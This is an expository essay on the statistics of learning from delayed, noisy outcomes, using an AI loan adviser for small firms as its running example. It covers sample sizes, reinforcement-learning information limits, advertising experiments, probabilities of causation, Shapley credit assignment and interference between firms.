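The same 16,800 firms could in principle test 1,000 decisions if each changed survival by two percentage points. But together those decisions would account for almost half of the variation in survival (1,000 × 0.02²/4 = 0.1, out of 0.21), which is implausible because skill, rent and competitors matter so much. Probably a few decisions matter and most have tiny effects. Testing 1,000 decisions at once would also produce about 50 false alarms if none of them mattered. To keep the chance of even one false alarm at 5%, the developer would need roughly 26,000 firms per group.

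### What pooling buys

The developer can detect tiny effects by testing similar decisions together. Suppose it sorts the 1,000 decisions into ten bundles of 100, one of them covering everything the adviser says about prices. For each firm, it randomly makes the whole bundle more cautious or bolder. If each decision has an effect of 0.002 points, the bundle has an effect of 0.2 points, and detecting it takes about 840,000 firms per group instead of the 8.4 billion needed for a single decision. Bundling m decisions divides the number of firms needed by m².

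Testing decisions as a bundle works only if they push survival in the same direction. If caution about prices helps in 50 of the decisions and does equal harm in the other 50, the bundle has no net effect, and studying more firms will not reveal the separate effects. Even a clear result supports only adopting or rejecting the bundle as a whole.

The two-point effect of advice to borrow is an average over bakeries, garages and software firms. Measuring it separately in ten kinds of firm would take 168,000 firms. Establishing that the effect is two points larger in one kind of firm than in another would take about 67,000. A neural network automatically pools outcomes across firms, because an update that makes the adviser more likely to recommend a loan to one bakery usually does the same for similar bakeries. This makes better use of scarce outcomes, but it also spreads mistakes to firms that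 only look similar.

### How much information an outcome carries

We can express the same difficulty in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If 70% of firms survive, learning whether one of them did gives

−0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 ≈ 0.88 bits.

Nearly all of this is information about the owner, the market and luck. Suppose the developer thinks it equally likely that borrowing is two points better than waiting or two points worse. A firm told to borrow then has either a 70% or a 68% chance of surviving. Writing H(p) for the formula above with p in place of 0.7, its outcome carries

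H(0.69) − ½[H(0.70) + H(0.68)] ≈ 0.0003 bits

about which of the two is true. The developer would need at least 3,000 firms to collect one bit, and in practice more.

The philosopher Toby Ord made a similar estimate for reinforcement learning in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). A model learning to predict text gains about 3 bits from each token for most of its training. If it instead works through a long problem and finds out only whether it succeeded, it gains at most one bit from the whole attempt. That is less than one bit per 10,000 tokens for the reasoning problems of the time, and less than one per million for the longest tasks. Ord cites Steve Newman's point that a model whose tasks take a month to finish would make slow progress, because it would learn only one bit per month.

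Even one bit per outcome would be a great improvement for the loan adviser. If each conversation with an owner runs to 3,000 tokens, data on which firms survive provide about one bit of information about the value of the advice per 9 million tokens. More importantly, when a model attempts the same coding problem many times, most of the variation in the results comes from what the model did, which isn't true of firm survival. A lab can also pay for more coding attempts, but it can't increase the number of firms that took advice two years ago.

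Ord stresses that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that some bits are worth far more than others. Reinforcement learning has worked very well despite the low figures. A more detailed score could carry more than one bit, so the adviser's developer might record profits as well as survival. But profits vary enormously between firms, and that kind of noise has left much larger experiments inconclusive.

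### The advertising experiments

Advertising is the best-documented case of small effects obscured by large noise. In *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2013) analyzed 25 randomized experiments with large American retailers and financial firms, which together spent $2.8 million on online ads. Most of the campaigns reached hundreds of thousands or millions of people, and the researchers could link ads to individual purchases.

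In a typical campaign, the retailer spent 14 cents per person. To earn a 25% return, the ads had to raise sales by 35 cents per person. But sales averaged $7 per person with a standard deviation of $75, because most people bought nothing and a few spent a lot. A very profitable campaign would therefore explain about 0.0005% of the variation in sales. An experiment with 200,000 people would fail to detect any effect of such a campaign 74% of the time, while one with two million would usually detect an effect.

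That would show only that the ads had some effect. Just three of the 25 experiments could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even, and the median experiment would have had to be nine times larger to do so. To distinguish a 10% return from breaking even, the median retail experiment would have needed to be 61 times larger. In the published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), the median confidence interval for the return is more than 100 percentage points wide.

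The loan adviser needs about a ninetieth as many cases as these advertisers because, relative to the noise, its two-point effect is about nine times as large as that of the typical profitable campaign. But advertisers learn their results within weeks.

The usual remedies helped only modestly. Customers' past purchases predicted up to 40% of the variation in sales. Even removing half of the variation would help no more than doubling the sample, and the same limit applies to a developer who uses a value function to reduce noise. Lewis and Rao also considered pooling results across campaigns. A company that kept running $500,000 experiments might learn the average return on all its advertising, but each experiment would add so little evidence about its own campaign that the company's estimate for that campaign would stay close to the average, which is a poor guide to any one campaign if campaigns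 differ a lot.

### One outcome for many steps

Computer scientists have studied how much harder it is to learn from a single result at the end than from a reward after every step. In the settings studied by Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, the extra cost is often moderate. If a limited range of experience covers every situation that matters, the number of attempts needed grows roughly as

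C × H³/ε²,

where H is the number of steps, ε is how far the learned policy may fall short of the best one, and C measures how varied the situations are. This is about H times as many attempts as with a reward at every step.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, found a similar penalty for learning from existing records and proved that no method can avoid it in general. If an adviser makes 20 recommendations to each firm, learning from its records could require around 20 times as many firms.

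These results assume that the final outcome is the sum of what each step contributed. Learning can take far more attempts when every step has to succeed, as with a combination lock, because a failed attempt looks the same whichever step went wrong. Ren and Xie prove that it may then take about 2ᴴ attempts for H steps, or about a million for 20 steps. Chen and colleagues construct a two-step problem where the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of features that describe the choices, although rewards at each step would make it easy.

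Small firms are probably closer to the first case, since most of them survive some bad advice. An exception is a plan that works only if the owner gets the loan, hires a baker and signs the lease in time. If the baker never arrives and the business closes, we can't tell from the closure whether the loan and the lease were good ideas.

### Two weeks and two years

Having more firms doesn't shorten a two-year wait for outcomes. Sigerson and colleagues cite evidence from 13 organizations that most experiments in the industry last two weeks or less, which partly explains how large platforms can run so many. A company that runs 10,000 two-week experiments a year has about 385 in progress at any moment. If it could run only that many at once, it could finish fewer than 200 two-year experiments a year. The limit isn't strict because experiments can share users, but a long experiment also ties up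 engineers and keeps some people on a worse product.

At least seven platforms represented at the workshop run tests of a single feature for three months or more. In a Pinterest test that lasted over a year, notification badges raised the number of daily users by 7% at first, but by only 2.5% later.

Waiting longer can also make an effect harder to detect. Lewis and Rao show that adding another week of sales helps only if the ad's effect in that week is more than about half its average effect so far. Otherwise the week adds more noise than information. If an ad raises sales by 5% in the first week and 2% in the second, the average is 3.5%, so the third week is worth including only if its effect is above 1.75%. A developer who measured profits would face the same choice with advice whose benefits fade quickly. Two years of data are most valuable for advice whose effects grow or reverse, such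 as advice about a loan with late repayments.

### When the adviser keeps changing

By the time the two years are over, the developer will have replaced the model. Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). At that pace, Google would release nearly sixty models in two years. Google had also been releasing its cheaper Flash models about every four weeks, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). These counts exaggerate the turnover somewhat, because companies sell several models side by side and some new models differ little from the last. Neon, for example, scored only one point higher than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis' index of general ability.

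Suppose the developer gives a random half of the owners its adviser for two years and replaces the underlying model every three months. The trial then measures the effect of having the adviser during those two years, with those eight models in that order, but it can't show which models helped. The developer wants to know about the eighth model, which had only three months to affect anyone's survival.

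The developer could instead keep the first model unchanged for the whole trial. The result would be clear, but it would apply to a model that nobody would still choose, and the owners would miss two years of improvements. The developer could also keep one group on the old model while the other gets every update, which would measure the combined value of the updates. Sigerson and colleagues list separating the effects of such updates as an unsolved problem. They add that a system that learns from its users keeps changing even if no engineer modifies it.

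Old results are more useful if they are about the advice rather than the model that gave it. Knowing that version 3 kept more firms open than version 2 is of little use once both are retired. But if firms with steady sales did better when told to borrow, that finding could still guide version 60, because owners may well react to the same recommendation in the same way whichever model produced it. The developer can also use inverse-propensity weighting to estimate from old records how a new model's choices would have turned out.

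For the old result to hold, "borrow" has to mean the same thing in the new model's advice, including the size and terms of the loan. The firms, interest rates, owners' trust in the adviser and later advice also have to be similar. Later advice matters because a loan may help only if the adviser afterwards warns the owner to keep cash for the repayments. To detect from new outcomes that a two-point effect had disappeared, the developer would need about 16,800 firms per group both before and after the change, and would have to wait another two years.

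### What a billion users could show

The strongest objection to all these estimates is that AI companies have very many users. If a company with a billion users could randomize one decision for all of them and learn a yes-or-no outcome as variable as firm survival for each, it could detect an effect of about 0.008 percentage points, far smaller than any bank or medical trial can detect.

Only some of those users run firms, and fewer still ask about loans. But if 100,000 owners a year ask whether to borrow, and agree to random advice when the case is close, the company can detect effects as small as about 0.8 points. It could also measure a two-point effect separately in five kinds of firm. The company could therefore measure moderate effects of advice on common questions, provided it can find out what happened to the firms. A startup with 2,000 clients could not measure these effects. Lewis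 and Rao predicted a similar advantage for the largest advertisers, because only they can run experiments big enough to be informative.

Scale also helps in detecting rare disasters. If one kind of advice doubled the risk of some ruinous event from 1 in 10,000, the company would need about 235,000 people per group to detect the change, and about 16 million per group to detect a 10% increase from the same starting risk.

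Even with a billion users, effects of 0.002 points from individual decisions would still be undetectable. The effects of advice for unusual situations would also be undetectable unless they were large. If 200 shipyards a year ask a certain question, a year of outcomes would be enough to detect only effects of about 18 points or more. More users won't help with decisions that few people ever make, such as whether a country should raise its interest rates. There are only about 200 countries, so even if every government decided at random, an effect on an outcome as uncertain as a firm's survival would have to be about 18 points to be detectable.

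## Whether credit can go to a single action

The owner who borrowed and stayed in business couldn't learn whether the advice saved her firm, even from a trial large enough to measure both survival rates exactly.

Many different mixtures of saved and ruined firms produce rates of 70% after advice to borrow and 68% after advice to wait. The table gives the two most extreme ones, for every 100 firms:

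| | Fewest firms affected | Most firms affected |
|---|---|---|
| Survive on either advice | 68 | 38 |
| Saved by advice to borrow | 2 | 32 |
| Ruined by advice to borrow | 0 | 30 |
| Fail on either advice | 30 | 0 |

In both columns, 70 firms survive if the adviser tells them all to borrow, and 68 survive if it tells them all to wait. A perfect trial would therefore give the same result whether the advice mattered to two firms or to 62. Kallus (2022) proves in *What's the Harm?* that even unlimited data can't show how many firms the advice mattered to, unless the analyst can sort firms into groups in which the outcome of one kind of advice is certain.

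### The probability of necessity

The owner wants to know the probability of necessity, which is the chance that an outcome would not have happened without an action, given that both did happen. For her, it is the chance that a firm told to borrow, and still trading, would have failed if the adviser had told it to wait. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derived the tightest possible limits on it. Write B for the survival rate after advice to borrow and W for the survival rate after advice to wait. With randomized data,

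max(0, B − W)/B ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(B, 1 − W)/B.

The lower limit is 0.02/0.70, or about 3%, and the upper limit is 0.32/0.70, or about 46%. The owner's firm would therefore probably have survived anyway, but the trial alone doesn't support a more precise estimate.

If the developer assumes that advice to borrow never ruins a firm, the range shrinks to its lower end, 3%. Tian and Pearl point out that epidemiologists rely on a similar assumption, usually without stating it, when they estimate what share of an illness to attribute to a cause. The assumption is a poor one for loans, since repayments must cause some firms to fail. The upper end is also implausible, because it requires that no firm would fail under both kinds of advice, and some surely would. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) shows more generally that the true share of people harmed reaches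 limits like these only under extreme conditions.

Knowing more about the firms can narrow the range. Suppose half of them are strong, with survival rates of 95% after advice to borrow and 93% after advice to wait, and half are weak, with rates of 45% and 43%. The averages are still 70% and 68%. Only 7 in 100 strong firms fail after advice to wait, so advice to borrow can have saved at most 7 in 100 of them. Only 45 in 100 weak firms survive after advice to borrow, so it can have saved at most 45 in 100 of those. Among all firms that survived after advice to borrow, the upper limit on the share saved by the advice falls from 46% to 37%. For the strong firms among them, the range is much narrower, between 2% and 7%.

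Knowing part of how the advice works also helps, as *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows in general terms. Suppose that 60% of owners told to borrow take out a loan, compared with 20% of those told to wait. Suppose also that no owner does the opposite of the advice out of contrariness, and that the advice affects a firm's survival only through the loan. The advice then changes the decisions of 40 owners in 100, so it can have saved or ruined at most 40 firms in total. Since it saved two more than it ruined, it saved at most 21, and the upper limit is 30%.

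### What ordinary records add

Ordinary records are misleading about average effects, but they can help with individual effects. Suppose a bank's human advisers gave the same two kinds of advice to the same kinds of firm, choosing case by case, and 85% of their clients survived. If they had told every client to wait, only 68% would have survived, as in the trial. So at least 17 clients in every 100 survived only because a banker told them to borrow. For a survivor in the trial who was told to borrow, the minimum probability that the advice saved the firm rises from 3% to 17/70, or 24%. But advice to borrow raises survival by only two points on average, so it must also do harm. The bankers must have known which firms to steer away from a loan, because telling every firm to borrow would ruin at least 15 in 100.

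Tian and Pearl give an example, with invented figures, of a lawsuit over a patient who chose to take a drug and died. In a randomized trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 without it. If a patient given the drug in the trial died, the probability that the drug was to blame is therefore at least 12.5%. That limit doesn't apply to the patient in the lawsuit, who chose the drug. In ordinary records, half of all patients chose the drug, and 2 per 1,000 of them died, compared with 28 per 1,000 of those who avoided it. The deaths among the avoiders come to 14 per 1,000 patients overall, which is exactly how many would die if nobody took the drug. So no patient who chose the drug would have died without it, and the probability that the drug was to blame for the death in the lawsuit is 100%.

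These calculations assume that the trial and the records cover the same population, and that an action has the same effect whoever chooses it. In *Personalized Decision Making* (2022), Mueller and Pearl recommend combining trial data with records, but acknowledge that trial patients are selected and that taking part changes what they expect. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023), Dawid and Senn think the necessary conditions will almost never hold in practice. An AI adviser's own records would add little, because its choices, unlike the bankers', reflect nothing about a firm beyond the saved context.

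Dawid and Senn also doubt that there is always a fact about what would have happened under different advice. If luck after the advice affects whether a firm survives, a firm that borrowed may have had a 68% chance of surviving on the opposite advice, with no definite answer to whether it would have survived. They argue that a definite answer makes sense only if the present state of the world determines everything that follows.

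### When "but for the advice" fails

The probability of necessity relies on what lawyers call the but-for test, under which the advice saved the firm if the firm would have failed without it. This test gives odd results even when we know everything that happened.

Suppose the owner needs cash by Friday to pay her supplier. Her loan arrives on Thursday, and on the same day a customer pays a large overdue bill. Either sum alone would have saved the firm, a situation philosophers call overdetermination. By the but-for test, neither the loan nor the payment saved it, because the other would have been enough.

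One cause can also act before another that would have had the same effect, which is called preemption. Suppose the adviser recommends the loan on Monday, and the owner's accountant would have recommended it on Tuesday if the owner hadn't already applied. The owner would have borrowed in any case, so the adviser's recommendation fails the but-for test, even though she acted on it and the accountant never mentioned the loan. In the standard example, which Halpern (2015) discusses in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later.

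Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of actual causation, meaning causation in a particular case, to deal with such examples. The analyst first writes down the relevant variables and an equation for how each depends on the others. In Halpern's 2015 version, an event is then a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- The event and the outcome both happened.
- Without the event, the outcome would have been different, provided that we hold some set of other variables (possibly none) at the values they actually had.
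- No smaller part of the event meets the other conditions by itself.

In the accountant example, we remove the adviser's recommendation but hold fixed the fact that the accountant never recommended a loan. The owner then doesn't borrow and the firm fails, so the adviser's recommendation was a cause of the firm's survival. The accountant's readiness to recommend a loan was not a cause, because removing it makes no difference, whatever we hold fixed.

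Removing the loan makes no difference if the customer's payment stays in place. The firm fails only if we remove both, so together they are the cause of its survival, and the loan is only part of that cause. Earlier versions of the definition let the analyst suppose the payment was never made, which makes the loan a cause by itself.

Halpern knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one. The answer also depends on how the analyst describes the situation. If the equations include a variable for whether the firm survived thanks to the loan, the payment or both, the 2015 definition makes the loan a full cause, although nothing about the firm has changed. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl accept that a causal claim is true only relative to a particular model. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) discusses experiments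 in which people agreed on the equations but still judged causes differently. Researchers are still revising the definition. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) lists several refinements, including one from 2025 for systems that involve chance, as a small firm's survival does.

### Dividing credit between several actions

A developer who wants to reward each action separately needs a number for each one, but even a perfect definition of actual causation would only sort actions into causes and non-causes. The usual choice for this number is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort.

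Suppose the adviser can tell an owner to borrow, to hire a salesperson, or both. Survival is 68% with neither piece of advice, 70% with advice to borrow alone, 69% with advice to hire alone, and 75% with both. Together the two add seven points. To divide these, we add the pieces of advice one at a time, in every possible order, and average what each one adds:

- borrow: ½(2 + 6) = 4 points
- hire: ½(1 + 5) = 3 points.

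Advice to borrow adds two points if it comes first and six if it comes after advice to hire. The Shapley value averages an action's contribution over every possible order. Shapley showed that this is the only rule under which the shares add up to the total, interchangeable contributors get equal shares, a contributor who never changes anything gets nothing, and the shares from two separate efforts can be added together. In the overdetermined case, the loan and the customer's payment each get half the credit, which seems reasonable.

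*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) uses this rule to separate skill from luck in a single recorded attempt at a task. Its program picks some of the actions at random, replaces them with actions from a baseline policy, and replays the attempt. It keeps the original chance events as long as the replay matches what happened, and draws new ones where it doesn't. It estimates each action's Shapley value from the differences in outcome.

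Li and colleagues tested their method on a 100-step task in which the first action leads to one of two branches. In the "skill" branch the last action decides the reward, and in the "luck" branch a coin toss does. A good method should give the last action no credit in the luck branch, and should give the first action more credit for choosing skill. None of the earlier methods they examined got all of this right. When rewards were free of noise, several of those methods still learned the task at least as well as the new one. When the researchers added noise with a standard deviation three times the size of the reward, the new method did best, because using the same chance events in both runs cancels much of the noise.

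The method needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state, so it can't be used on firms. Li and colleagues also have to assume that the chance events that would follow one action are independent of those that would follow another, which data from the task can't confirm. They note that any task of this kind can be described this way without changing its probabilities. But other descriptions fit the same probabilities and give different answers about what would have happened in one attempt, just as 2 saved firms and 32 saved firms fit the same trial.

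Another objection, which applies to Shapley values in general, is that they divide joint effects by a convention about fairness, even if we know every survival rate exactly. Advice to borrow adds two points alone, advice to hire adds one, and another four appear only when an owner hears both. Shapley's rule splits those four equally, which gives borrowing four points in total and hiring three. If the owner heard the advice to borrow first, someone could equally well give borrowing two points and hiring five, on the grounds that the later advice made the difference. Both divisions add up to seven and agree with every survival rate, so no experiment could show that one is correct.

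The choice of baseline matters just as much. Li and colleagues calculated credit for a 13-step task in which an agent collects a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal. When the baseline was an agent that acts at random, nearly every step received similar credit. When it was an agent that takes the shortest path but ignores walls, the steps after the door received almost none, and the credit went to collecting the key, opening the door and some of the moves before it. Li and colleagues say that their values measure credit relative to the baseline, "not in absolute terms".

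### When one firm's gain is another's loss

All these calculations assume that a firm's survival depends only on the advice its own owner hears. But a bakery that borrows to buy a second oven may take customers from the bakery across the road. Statisticians call it interference when one person's outcome depends on what was done to others.

Interference can make a randomized comparison misleading even about averages. Suppose a firm's chance of survival is

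69% + 2 points if its owner is told to borrow − 2 points × the share of firms in town told to borrow.

If the developer tells a random half of each town's firms to borrow, 70% of those firms survive and 68% of the others do, as in the loan trial. But 69% survive whether it tells every firm to borrow or every firm to wait. An adviser trained on the trial's results would recommend borrowing to every firm, which would not increase the number that survive.

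Cai and Szeidl (2022), in *Indirect Effects of Access to Finance*, studied a similar case in China, working with a bank that was introducing a loan without collateral for small firms. Their experiment covered 3,173 firms in 78 local markets, each a cluster of shops and services specializing in something like building materials. In 37 markets, loan officers visited a random 80% of the firms every month to explain the loan and help with applications. They visited half the firms in 10 markets and none in the other 31.

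The visits raised a firm's sales by about 10%. But a firm whose competitors all received visits sold about 9% less than one whose competitors received none, so the firms as a group gained nothing detectable. Customers did gain, because visited firms improved their service and lowered their prices. Cai and Szeidl estimate that the loans returned 74% a year to borrowers, mostly at competitors' expense, and 60% to society as a whole, mostly through gains to customers. A developer that looked only at whether firms survived would miss the gains to customers.

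An officer's visit to one firm also helped neighboring businesses that weren't competitors, probably because shoppers looked around while they were there. Word of the loan spread to firms that no officer had visited, but not between neighboring competitors, who seem to have kept it to themselves. Similarly, an owner whom the adviser told to wait could borrow after talking to a friend who had heard the opposite.

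A developer can deal with interference by randomizing whole towns or markets. Comparing towns where every firm is advised to borrow with towns where every firm is advised to wait measures the effect of advising everyone. Varying the share of firms treated in each market, as Cai and Szeidl did, also separates a firm's own gain from its competitors' losses.

The price is a much larger study, because firms in the same town share their luck. If a factory closes, every café nearby suffers. With m firms per town and a correlation of ρ between the outcomes of two firms in the same town, the usual sample size has to be multiplied by

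1 + (m − 1)ρ.

If ρ is only 0.02 and each town has 100 firms, the multiplier is about 3. The 8,400 firms per group needed to detect a two-point difference then become about 25,000, or 250 towns per group. Larger towns don't help much. With 1,000 firms in each, the developer still needs 176 towns per group, and it needs at least 168 however large the towns are. Randomizing towns also works only if competition stays within them. For firms that sell online to the whole country, there may be no separate markets to compare.

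### What training needs and what blame needs

Training doesn't require knowing whether advice saved or ruined a particular firm. The average update in policy-gradient training depends only on how often similar firms survive after each kind of advice, so it is the same whether advice to borrow saved 2 firms in 100 and ruined none, or saved 32 and ruined 30. Li and colleagues prove that their Shapley credits also lead to the same average update as rewarding every action with the full final result. Better credit can make training less noisy without changing its objective. With interference, where advice to one firm affects others, the relevant average is the effect of changing everyone's advice, which a comparison within towns can get wrong.

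Medical researchers have also argued about whether averages are enough for decisions. Mueller and Pearl imagine a drug that raises survival from 21% to 49% among both men and women in a trial. By adding invented records of who chose the drug, they work out that it saves 28% of women and kills none, but saves 49% of men and kills 21%. They conclude that men have a serious reason to hesitate. Dawid and Senn reply that a doctor who can't tell which men the drug would kill should still give it to all of them, since 49% then survive instead of 21%. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) likewise warns that more people will generally die if doctors choose treatments by individual counterfactuals.

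Dawid and Senn are right if the aim is to save as many people as possible. Mueller and Pearl's calculation still gives researchers a reason to look for a trait that identifies the men at risk, because withholding the drug from only those men would raise survival among men to 70%. Once researchers know the trait, however, they can find the harm by comparing averages within each group. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) proves that, under Mueller and Pearl's own assumptions, a comparison of averages always gives the same answer about harm as their calculation if both use the same information.

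Averages aren't enough if the developer thinks ruining a firm is worse than failing to save one. Suppose it counts each ruined firm twice. Advice that saves 2 firms in 100 and ruins none then scores +2, but advice that saves 32 and ruins 30 scores 32 − 60 = −28. The developer should recommend borrowing only in the first case, but the trial can't distinguish the two. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) suggests asking how the harm happens as well as what share of people are harmed, since a cancer treatment can shrink a tumor and still harm the patient through its side effects. For loans, this would mean asking how many firms the repayments ruin.

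Engineers who investigate a particular failure need to explain that single case. In *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* (2026), Li, Lee and colleagues studied a program that scored 15 points instead of 21 at Pong when the screen went black at 15 moments. They replayed the game with and without individual blackouts and found that only two of the blackouts had lowered its score.

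Blame and compensation also concern particular people. In a civil lawsuit, the person who suffered a loss usually has to show that the defendant's action more probably than not caused it, which means a probability of necessity above 50%. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often asked instead whether the action at least doubled the risk. If there is no confounding, the two are linked by

probability of necessity ≥ 1 − 1/RR,

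where RR is the risk with the action divided by the risk without it. If bad advice raised the share of firms that fail from 10% to 25%, RR would be 2.5, and the advice would have caused at least 60% of the failures among firms that received it. The reverse doesn't hold. In the invented drug case the trial's risk ratio was only 1.14, yet the drug had certainly killed the patient who chose it.

Now suppose the adviser told an owner to borrow, her firm closed, and she sues the developer. In the trial, 30% of firms failed after advice to borrow and 32% after advice to wait, so advice to borrow reduced the risk on average. But it may have caused none or all of the failures that followed it. Based on the trial alone, the probability that it ruined her firm could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. Assuming that such advice never ruins a firm would decide the case against her in advance. A court would have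 to check her records to see whether the repayments emptied her account, whether she had already planned to borrow, and whether her customers had left before the loan arrived.
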